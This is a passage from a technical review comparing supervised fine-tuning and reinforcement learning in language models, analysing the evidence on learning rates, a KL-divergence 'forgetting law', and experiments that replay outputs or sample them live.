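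### Learning rate as a rival explanation

Lai and colleagues trained SFT with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and RL with $10^{-6}$. This raises the possibility that SFT forgets because researchers train it too aggressively. Batch sizes and gradients also differed, however, so the learning rates do not mean that SFT moved the weights ten times as far.

To address this, Chen and colleagues ran Self-SFT at learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. The lower rate reduced forgetting but could not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. They concluded that SFT faces a real trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. But they tested no rates between these two, which differ by a factor of ten, and this experiment did not include SFT on the larger model's solutions.

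The bell-curve simulation has a similar weakness. It ran forward KL, which represents SFT, at learning rates of 0.15 and 0.01, and reverse KL at 0.01. Forward KL caused forgetting at the higher rate and failed to learn the new task at the lower one. The simulation tested no rates in between, so it can't rule out one at which forward KL learns the new task without forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues reran the language-model comparison with the same training data and searched for SFT settings that cause less forgetting. The table again gives gain and drop. Its first column shows results with the learning rates from Chen and colleagues' released code.

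| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

In the first row, where SFT had caused the most forgetting, a 33-point drop became a small improvement, and the model also learned more. The learning rate fell from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-5}$ and the batch size from 128 to 16. With 12,000 examples and two passes through the data, the model received about 1,500 small updates instead of 190 large ones. Because the solutions still came from the 70-billion-parameter model and were still fixed before training, neither their source nor their timing can explain the difference between the two SFT runs.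 Off-policy data therefore did not by itself make the model forget.

The original settings are uncertain. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the larger models, a tenth of the rate in their code. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting at the higher rate. At the lower rate, with a smaller batch, their IFEval run dropped by only 1.6 points, so the learning rate in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the 27.8-point drop that Chen and colleagues report.

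The rerun is also uneven, because it compares tuned SFT with GRPO at one setting. GRPO still learned more and forgot less when the 1-billion-parameter model trained on MMLU. On IFEval, GRPO forgot less but SFT learned more. Tuning closed the gap for the larger model and narrowed it for the smaller one.

Other results mostly support the objection. Joshi and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, as finding that smaller learning rates can reduce the damage with similar performance on the new task. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), cutting SFT's learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ lowered scores by less than a point on each of two mathematics competitions. It also raised the IFEval score after training from 54.4% to 68.9%, compared with 73.9% before training.

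A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematical reasoning for one pass through the data. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. Ren and colleagues found elsewhere that scores on other tasks fall early in this kind of training and then recover, so the run at the lower rate may have ended before its IFEval score had recovered as far.

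The objection is weaker against Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied SFT's learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ and its batch size from 16 to 128. Those ranges include the settings that worked best in Joshi and colleagues' MMLU run with the 8-billion-parameter model. But the two groups' results on the chemistry questions conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues report that SFT could not reach high accuracy without substantial forgetting at 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and gained 34.6 points on the questions, while losing 1.4 on their tests for forgetting. Those tests covered more than Shenfeld and colleagues' did, and the two papers may mean different things by "high accuracy", but neither difference clearly explains the conflict.

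Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose which run to report. The SFT run that Joshi and colleagues selected for the best chemistry score gained only 2.2 points more than the run that balanced learning and forgetting, but forgot 7.1 points more. On the 97-question tool-use test, training with a high learning rate scored one point (a single question) higher than training with a lower one, but retained 9.3 points less on other tasks.

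In these experiments, SDFT, the on-policy method, kept more of the model's old abilities across a wider range of learning rates than SFT, although it also forgot badly at the highest ones. Careful tuning made SFT competitive on chemistry and tool use, but not on the bar exam, where it had to forget more to learn the task. When forgetting was limited to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and SDFT gained 18.5. Both methods used the same demonstrations, but SDFT trained on the student's own answers and on a teacher's probabilities for every token, so its advantage cannot be credited to fresh sampling alone.

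## Testing whether distance from the starting model explains forgetting

In Joshi and colleagues' reruns, SFT on the same data caused severe forgetting at one learning rate and almost none at another. A good explanation of forgetting therefore has to cover more than the choice between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that what matters is how far training has moved the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over prompts from the new task:

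$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

They call the relationship an empirical forgetting law, meaning that $D$ predicts how much the model forgets, whichever algorithm trained it. If this law holds, RL would forget less because sampling from the current model keeps $D$ small. A developer could also use $D$ to estimate forgetting during training without testing every old ability.

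### A small task with many right answers

Training language models with RL to convergence hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task called ParityMNIST from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The network's label is correct if it is even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. For a handwritten 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As in Countdown, many different policies can be perfectly accurate.

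The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these digits and 500 clothing images from FashionMNIST. They labeled each digit with a random digit of the right parity. They then fine-tuned the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing images.

The experiment used two arbitrary labelings for SFT. One labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other randomly picked 0 or 4 for each even digit and 1 or 5 for each odd digit. Both labelings are always correct. The RL arm used GRPO and rewarded any label of the right parity.

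For each method, the researchers combined 15 learning rates with two schedules and one or two passes through the data, for 60 complete runs, or about 500 counting mid-training checkpoints as separate runs. RL reached high accuracy while forgetting more slowly than SFT, and the two SFT labelings had different trade-off curves. But when they plotted forgetting against $D$, the points from RL and both SFT labelings fell along one curve.

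### Comparing KL with other measures of change

A quadratic curve through these points had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Other measures of how much the network had changed did worse:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| KL, starting model first (the law) | 0.96 |
| KL, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
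| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, three measures | 0.34, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Activation change, two measures | 0.52, 0.55 |

Some correlation is expected, because a run with a tiny learning rate barely changes the network and forgets almost nothing. But the same reasoning applies to changes in weights and activations, which predicted forgetting much less well. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in language models, where several measures of weight change looked no different between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't.

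Shenfeld and colleagues also examined individual training steps and found that steps causing a larger change in KL on the digits tended to point more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. This links distance to forgetting within a run, as well as between finished models.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights, and found that this doesn't explain RL's performance. Mukherjee and colleagues had argued in 2025 that RL updates are sparse, leaving most weights untouched, while SFT updates are dense. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many developers use to save memory. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged after rounding. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the updates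 were no longer sparse and the models performed identically.

In language models, the quadratic fit between KL and forgetting had a lower $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. However, the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that the scatter is only noise.

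### Why filtering keeps a model close to its sampler

The second half of the explanation is that on-policy training keeps the KL small. The argument begins with a lemma that keeping only the correct outputs sampled from a model gives the fully correct distribution closest to that model.

Let $\pi$ be the sampler, $C$ the set of correct outputs, and $p$ the probability that $\pi$ produces a correct output, with $p > 0$. Filtering gives the distribution $\pi_C(y) = \pi(y)/p$ on $C$ and zero elsewhere. Now take any other distribution $q$ that produces only correct outputs. Since $\pi(y) = p\,\pi_C(y)$ for every correct output,

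$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{y\in C} q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p\,\pi_C(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_C) + \log\frac{1}{p}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The KL before it is never negative and is zero only when $q = \pi_C$, so filtering gives the unique minimum.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, and only A and B are correct, so it is right 40% of the time. Filtering out the wrong answers raises the probability of A to 0.75 and B to 0.25. This filtered distribution is $\ln(1/0.4) = \ln 2.5 = 0.92$ nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) from the starting model. A teacher that always answers B is also always correct, but its distance is $\ln(1/0.1) = \ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. A teacher that gives A and B equally often is only 1.06 nats away. Data from another source can therefore be nearly as close to the starting model as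 its own correct answers are, or much further away.

The lemma uses KL with the new distribution first, while the forgetting law puts the starting model first. In the law's direction, KL is infinite if the starting model sometimes gives a wrong answer and the new policy never does. KL stays finite for real models because they never assign exactly zero probability to an output.

A decomposition in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows how the two directions are related. If the starting model is right with probability $p$ and the trained model with probability $s$, then

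$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = p\ln\frac{p}{s} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-s} + p\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^+\,\|\,\pi^+) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^-\,\|\,\pi^-)$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the model's distribution over correct outputs and $\pi^-$ its distribution over wrong ones. At a fixed success rate, the KL is smallest when the model keeps the starting model's relative probabilities within each group. The same policy minimizes the KL in the other direction, although the two directions can give different distances for other policies.

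The first two terms depend only on accuracy. If the four-answer model keeps its starting proportions, its KL is 0.75 nats at 90% accuracy and 2.09 at 99%. The law's measure of distance therefore includes some of what the model has learned, so KL comparisons are clearest between models with equal accuracy. *Denser ≠ Better* assumes the law holds for models matched this way.

### From one filter to a whole training run

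To extend the lemma to a whole run, Shenfeld and colleagues treat RL as two alternating operations. The model's current policy is first filtered to give $q_t$, its distribution over correct outputs. Training then finds the policy that best fits $q_t$ among those the model can represent, a set called $\Pi$:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

According to their theorem, repeating these operations leads to the fully correct policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. On-policy training would then keep the policy as close as possible to its starting point, even without a KL penalty.

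The proof assumes a finite set of outputs and a reward of 0 or 1. $\Pi$ must contain a fully correct policy and be an exponential family, in which the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family, so RL may not reach the closest solution. They also assume that every policy in $\Pi$ gives every output nonzero probability. If any outputs are wrong, such a policy can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it, so the theorem can only describe the limit.

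How much on-policy sampling contributes depends heavily on the assumption of exact fitting. If the model can represent any distribution over the four answers, the first fit already gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25, so the procedure ends after one round and sampling again adds nothing.

Ordinary REINFORCE takes a small step towards the filtered distribution instead of fitting it exactly, so it reaches a different result. Suppose the model has a separate logit for each answer. The average first step is proportional to $0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$ for A and $0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.06$ for B, so A pulls further ahead. With very small steps, A has more than 90% of the probability assigned to correct answers by the time accuracy reaches 90%, and its share continues to rise towards 100%. A model that always answers A is $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$ nats from the start, measured in the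 lemma's direction. That is closer than the teacher that always answers B, but further than the minimum of 0.92, which SFT on the starting model's filtered answers would reach if trained to convergence.

### Training on the closest correct labels

To test directly how much the labels matter, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct label distribution closest to the starting model's for each ParityMNIST image. They then trained the network with SFT on labels sampled from these distributions, a method they call oracle SFT. Oracle SFT retained more accuracy on clothing than RL did and had the best trade-off of all the methods.

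This is good evidence that the data matter more than the algorithm in this setting. All the SFT arms used the same loss, prompts and network, but changing the labels made SFT go from worse than RL to better. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off, which fits this conclusion.

The oracle result also weakens the case for fresh sampling. The researchers define the oracle labels using the law's direction of KL, but the part of that KL that depends on the choice of correct labels is smallest at the filtered distribution. The oracle labels are therefore the ones Self-SFT would use if it sampled from the starting network and kept the labels with the right parity. The network got the benefit without having to sample again as it changed.

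This may be easier in ParityMNIST than in a language model. The network had already seen digits with random labels of the right parity, so the oracle labels probably resembled its earlier training data. If the starting network gave the five correct labels equal probability, the scheme that always uses one label would be $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats away, the scheme with two labels would be 0.92 nats away, and the oracle labels would be at zero distance. The oracle labels would also be more varied than the arbitrary labels, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of distance from that of variety.

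### An explanation based on separate peaks

The bell-curve simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that forgetting depends on which part of the model's distribution moves, as well as how far it moves. Reverse KL, which corresponds to RL, caused less forgetting than forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, only when the model's distribution had an extra peak that could move.

That spare peak held 25% of the probability and began 3 units from its target, more than four times its own standard deviation. A large change in the overall distribution therefore caused little forgetting, although the damage to the old peak grew as the starting distance increased to 4, 5 and 6 units.

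*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for SFT. It considers a model that mixes an old distribution $p_o$ and a new one $p_n$, with weight $\beta$ on the old one. Training on new data alone minimises

$$L(\beta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_n\,\|\,\beta p_o + (1-\beta)p_n\big)$$

The loss is zero at $\beta = 0$ and rises steadily with $\beta$, so minimizing it puts no weight on the old distribution, even though the model could represent that distribution perfectly. This happens as much because the training data contains no old data as because of the direction of KL. If the training data came from the full mixture, the same loss would be lowest at the correct weight.

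Neither analysis includes prompts, which limits how well they describe language models. The prompt usually makes clear whether the task is to solve an arithmetic puzzle or refuse a harmful request, so a model can learn one without taking probability away from the other. Forgetting happens because the same parameters handle both. The simulations therefore don't directly contradict the KL law, which uses distance measured only on prompts from the new task.

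### Tests in language models

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL law on two small language models, estimating KL from 100 evaluation examples. Each cell below gives the drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the KL from the starting model.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
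| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL values are also hard to compare between tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points.

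Over all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. This is a harsher test than Shenfeld and colleagues' fit on ParityMNIST, because it pools different models and tasks, and the Countdown values dominate the scale. Taking the logarithm of KL raises the correlation to about 0.62.

The Self-SFT results are harder to reconcile with the lemma. Under the lemma, filtering the starting model's outputs gives the closest correct distribution, yet Self-SFT moved these models much further than GRPO did. One likely reason is that the lemma concerns the full distribution, while Chen and colleagues sampled only five outputs per prompt. Suppose all five are correct and different, and the starting model gave each a probability of 0.001. A model that learned to produce only these five, equally often, would be $\ln(0.2/0.001)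 = 5.3$ nats from the start. If the starting model was right half the time, the full filtered distribution would be only 0.69 nats away. Repeated training on a few samples, especially at a high learning rate, can therefore move a model much further than the closest correct distribution requires.

Tests by other groups in 2026 give the law mixed support. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on documents containing new facts, then correlated KL on the training subject with forgetting on IFEval and a mathematics test for one Llama and one Qwen model. With invented news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six runs, too few to rule out chance. The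 task also differs from those of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the model has to learn facts it could not have found by sampling its own answers.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting by adding a KL penalty to SFT on the news articles. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. The 3-billion-parameter version's score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty but only to 36.2% with it, though the smaller model also learned less from the articles. The same penalty can restrain one model more than another, so the weak result for the larger model doesn't by itself refute the law.

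Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, examined 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Each learned from its own outputs, while a frozen copy with extra information in its prompt supplied the target probabilities. Versions with higher KL from the starting model tended to score lower on old tasks, but the rank correlation was weak for KL per token (−0.19) and moderate for KL per output (−0.48). No version lost more than 3 points on average, so there was little forgetting to predict. They also computed KL with the trained model as the first argument, whereas the law puts the starting model first.

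Their results show that measuring KL per token or per answer can change which model appears to have moved further. After training on one logic task, a model had a KL of 4.10 nats per token, but its answers were only about five tokens long, so the total was 20.6 nats. A model trained on mathematics had a KL of only 0.09 nats per token, but its answers averaged 553 tokens and the total was 40.4 nats, about twice the first model's.

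There is also a theoretical reason why KL on the new task cannot always predict forgetting. A model could answer every new-task prompt exactly as before but give different answers to old ones. Its KL on the new task would be zero however much it had forgotten. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee based on KL measured on the old task instead:

$$\text{change in average reward} \;\leq\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

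$B$ is the bound on the reward, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an output, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL per token. With a reward between 0 and 1 and outputs of up to 100 tokens, a KL of 0.0002 per token guarantees that accuracy changes by no more than 10 points. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 100 points, which allows any change in accuracy. The paper argues that limiting KL on the new task prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old.

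Two SFT runs by Joshi and colleagues would allow a more direct test. Both trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with the same data and had similar gains, but only one caused forgetting. Training loss predicted forgetting no better than weight changes did, and KL is not among the signals they list. If the run that caused forgetting had a much larger KL on MMLU prompts, the law would explain a difference that the source and timing of the data cannot. If the KLs were similar, the law would fail on two runs with identical data.

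## Training on the same outputs, sampled live or replayed

Replaying a live run's outputs can show which property of on-policy data matters if the replay keeps some properties of the live data and changes others, for example by shuffling the outputs or giving each one a weight of 1. An exact replay can't show this because it reproduces the live run. A few studies have used looser replays, and others come close by varying when a model samples its own training outputs.

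### Shuffling the outputs of a live run

Tang and colleagues used a loose replay in 2024 to study training on human preferences. Both of their arms minimised the IPO loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{2}\right)^2$$

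This loss reaches zero when training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by exactly $\beta/2$ relative to the rejected one. Offline training used pairs from a fixed dataset. Online training sampled both responses from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset labeled which one was preferred.

On four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher. Offline training had the advantage in tuning, since its results were pooled from a sweep of settings while online training used one fixed setting.

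One possible reason for the gap was coverage, since an online run trains on responses from many successive versions of the model, which may be more varied than a fixed dataset. The researchers tested this by recording the responses from an online run, shuffling them and training offline on the result. They concluded that coverage could not convincingly explain the gap. However, training on the recorded responses in their original order reproduced the online run. The same responses therefore seem to help more when the model trains on them while it is still close to the version that generated them.

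That is the cleanest evidence among these studies that timing matters, because the two replays differ only in order. It may not carry over to SFT on correct outputs, because IPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses. Training against a rejected response may help early in a run but teach the model nothing later, when it no longer writes anything similar.

Offline training also improved when its responses resembled what the starting model would write, which Tang and colleagues describe as imitating the first stage of an online run. Better responses alone did not close the gap with online training. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the preferred response from a pair but worse at writing one, so learning to judge stored responses did not fully transfer to generating new ones.

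### Supervised training on an RL run's outputs

Chen and colleagues saved the outputs that a model generated during GRPO training and then used them for SFT. The SFT model improved slightly less on the new task than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more.

The two arms drew on the same pool of outputs but weighted them differently. With five outputs per prompt, GRPO gives a correct output four times as much weight when it is the only correct one as when four are correct. SFT weights all correct outputs equally, so it puts relatively more emphasis on problems the model already solves. The SFT arm also lacked GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model.

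Chen and colleagues don't report whether they kept the wrong outputs or preserved the order. They probably discarded the wrong ones, as in their other SFT arms, because SFT would otherwise have trained the model to repeat its mistakes. The order is harder to guess, and it affects how to interpret the result. If they kept the outputs in order, the model in training was probably always close to the one that generated them, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stale data. If they shuffled the outputs, stale data did little harm.

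Either way, the SFT model forgot little, even though it sampled nothing itself and received no reward. The benefit of RL must therefore come mostly from the outputs it produces, at least in this experiment.

Shenfeld and colleagues matched RL's trade-off by using SFT to train a second image network on labels from an RL-trained one. The labels came only from the finished RL network, not from the run's intermediate policies, so the researchers conclude that the final distribution matters and not the path training took to reach it.

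This conflicts with the finding that order matters in preference training, but the RL network's behavior on the image task is much easier to copy. The network chooses from ten labels, so one label for each of thousands of images gives a good estimate of how it distributes its choices. A language model's answer to a mathematics problem can take an enormous number of forms, and a handful of samples shows only a few of them. Shenfeld and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a language model.

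### Sampling once or before every pass

Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on IFEval and MMLU to compare Self-SFT with Iterative-SFT, which uses the same loss and filter. Self-SFT made two passes through its data. Iterative-SFT sampled again before every pass and continued until it matched the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's solutions. Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting, while Iterative-SFT caused little or none compared with GRPO.

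The first pass should be nearly the same in both methods, because both train on outputs the starting model has just written. Assuming the other settings match, the methods diverge only at the second pass, when Self-SFT repeats its old outputs and Iterative-SFT samples new ones. Iterative-SFT ran for as many rounds as needed, so less training doesn't explain why it forgot less.

However, the new outputs in the second pass come from a more recent version of the model, and the model has also not trained on them before. Self-SFT could have avoided repeating outputs, without changing its sampler, by drawing ten per prompt at the start and using five in each pass. Without such an arm, the comparison cannot separate the effect of when outputs are sampled from the effect of repeating them.

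The evidence is also narrow. The smaller Qwen model forgot little on IFEval even under Self-SFT, so fresh samples had little forgetting to prevent there, and MMLU is the more informative test. The comparison included no Llama models, although the model that Self-SFT damaged most was a Llama model.

#### Small delays within a round

Even methods that resample often use slightly old outputs, because they make several updates on each batch. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much this matters for learning mathematics. They used RAFT, a form of Iterative-SFT with short rounds. In each round the model answers 1,024 problems four times, and training uses only the correct answers. Their variant RAFT++ adjusts for the model's drift as GRPO does, by replacing each token's log-probability with

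$$\min\big(s,\ \mathrm{clip}(s,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big), \qquad s = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the answer, and clipping limits $s$ to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20% since sampling. Plain SFT would keep pushing it up.

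The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Uses wrong answers | Adjusts for drift | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | Yes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

All the trained models learned from the same problems and their own recent answers, with each method tuned separately. In this setup, SFT on correct answers came within a point of GRPO. Adjusting for slightly old answers removed most of RAFT's deficit, so the deficit came more from how RAFT handled those answers than from training without wrong ones.

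The adjustment weights each token by the ratio to correct for the age of the samples, then clips the ratio. The gain appears to come from the clipping, which limits how far training can push each stored answer. When Xiong and colleagues weighted tokens by the ratio without clipping it, accuracy fell below that of plain RAFT.

RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. The researchers think the loss of variety limited the model's exploration. They measured only performance on mathematics, so these results don't show whether clipping or training on wrong answers affects forgetting.

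### Mixing outputs from ten checkpoints

The results so far suggest that training outputs should come from a recent version of the model. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, tried to get the same benefit from stored data. Their method, trajectory-mixed supervision, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on a larger model's solutions and save ten checkpoints along the way.
2. Have each checkpoint answer every training prompt once.
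3. Return to the starting model and fine-tune it on a random mixture, in which 25% of the targets are the larger model's solutions and the rest are the checkpoints' answers.

The method uses no reward. It also does not present the outputs in the order they were generated, so the second model's first batch may include an answer from the last checkpoint.

The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 3B. MATH was one of the trained tasks, and ARC-Challenge is a science test used to measure forgetting. Final-SFT trains on answers from the fully fine-tuned model.

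| Method | Source of the training outputs | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.0 | 80.5 |
| SFT | Larger model | 80.3 | 42.7 |
| Self-SFT | Starting model | 77.4 | 51.8 |
| Final-SFT | Fine-tuned model | 79.6 | 45.2 |
| Trajectory mixture | Ten checkpoints and the larger model | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | Model in training | 81.5 | 80.2 |

The mixture retained almost as much as GRPO, and the other four models showed the same pattern. If the result is right, a model can avoid severe forgetting while training on stored answers from a different run, in random order. That would be evidence against timing as the explanation for RL's low forgetting.

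The size of the effect is hard to explain, however, because every ingredient of the mixture seems to come from a source that causes heavy forgetting when used alone. Greater variety is the obvious candidate, but the difference in variety may be too small to explain a gap of 27 points on ARC-Challenge. Self-SFT had one stored answer per prompt and the mixture had up to eleven targets, but all methods trained for only two epochs. If that means two draws per prompt, the chance of drawing the same target twice from the mixture is $0.25^2 + 10 \times 0.075^2 \approx 0.12$. The model would then train on two different targets for about 88% of prompts, whereas with Self-SFT it would train on the same target twice for every prompt.

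In a further test, Khan and colleagues drew the checkpoint answers only from roughly the last third of the original SFT run. The model then lost an average of 2.0 points on the other training tasks, compared with 2.3 points when all ten checkpoints were used and 35.1 with Final-SFT. Closeness to the starting model cannot easily explain this result, because the late checkpoints came from a run that was itself forgetting heavily. Khan and colleagues say that relying on late checkpoints can hurt retention on held-out tests, but they give no figures.

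The Self-SFT arm is also unclear. Its description mentions no filter for correctness, yet Self-SFT raised MATH accuracy by 15 points, which is a lot for a model learning from its own unfiltered answers. Low-temperature sampling, which favours the model's most likely answers, or an unreported filter could explain some of the gain. Khan and colleagues also claim an advantage over iterative SFT, but none of their arms resamples from the current model during SFT. Until another group reproduces the result, it is better treated as a reason to test variety than as proof that timing doesn't matter.

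### A model's own unfiltered outputs

Filtering gives a model something to learn from its own outputs. Without a filter, SFT should in theory change nothing, because the training data already match the model's distribution. In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a broad set of chat prompts, and the model's score on IFEval fell.

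The company reports that this happens at any practical learning rate, but the run it presents uses only one, which the researchers had chosen for a different experiment, so the claim deserves some caution. When the rate declined steadily to zero, the score eventually stopped falling but did not recover.

Thinking Machines suggests that the cause is noise in finite batches. The update averages to zero over all possible outputs, but any actual batch contains some answers more often than the model would produce them on average, so the update moves the model slightly. The stored outputs then no longer match the model exactly. According to this explanation, training becomes off-policy at that point, and errors build up over long answers as they do in ordinary SFT.

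A simple example supports the first half of this explanation but not the second. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean $\theta$ that starts at 0. At each step it takes the average $\bar{x}$ of $B$ samples and updates its mean:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta(\bar{x} - \theta)$$

If the samples always come from the starting model, $\bar{x}$ averages 0, so the update pulls $\theta$ back toward 0 whenever noise has moved it. The variance of $\theta$ settles at $\eta/\big(B(2-\eta)\big)$, which is about 0.005 when $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 10$. If the samples come from the current model, $\bar{x}$ averages $\theta$, so the update doesn't pull $\theta$ back. The variance then grows by $\eta^2/B = 0.001$ at every step and reaches 1 after a thousand steps. Since the KL from the starting model is $\theta^2/2$, the average KL at that point is about 190 times as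 large with live sampling.

Here the model drifts less when trained on old data than on fresh data. Off-policy data alone are therefore not enough to explain the decline in Qwen3-32B, but batch noise may be. A real network has billions of parameters, and small random changes in many of them can add up. Some of these changes may barely affect the loss on the chat prompts, so training would do little to reverse them, but they could still affect how well the model follows precise instructions.

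The example also shows that without a reward or a teacher, sampling from the current model gives only noise. In RL, the reward supplies a direction that persists from one batch to the next.

A model's own outputs can still reduce the damage from other training. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, and its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When chat answers sampled from Qwen3-8B made up 30% of the data, the score fell only to 79%, although the model learned less from the documents. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well. Both sets of answers used the same prompts and stayed fixed during training, so this is fairly direct evidence that it matters which model the answers come from, apart from when they are sampled.

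### Why Self-SFT moves so far from the starting model

When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, Self-SFT moved the model much further than GRPO did, with a KL of 39.3 against 4.1, and lost about 35 points on other tasks. This is unexpected because Self-SFT trains on samples from the correct distribution closest to the starting model, which should barely move the model.

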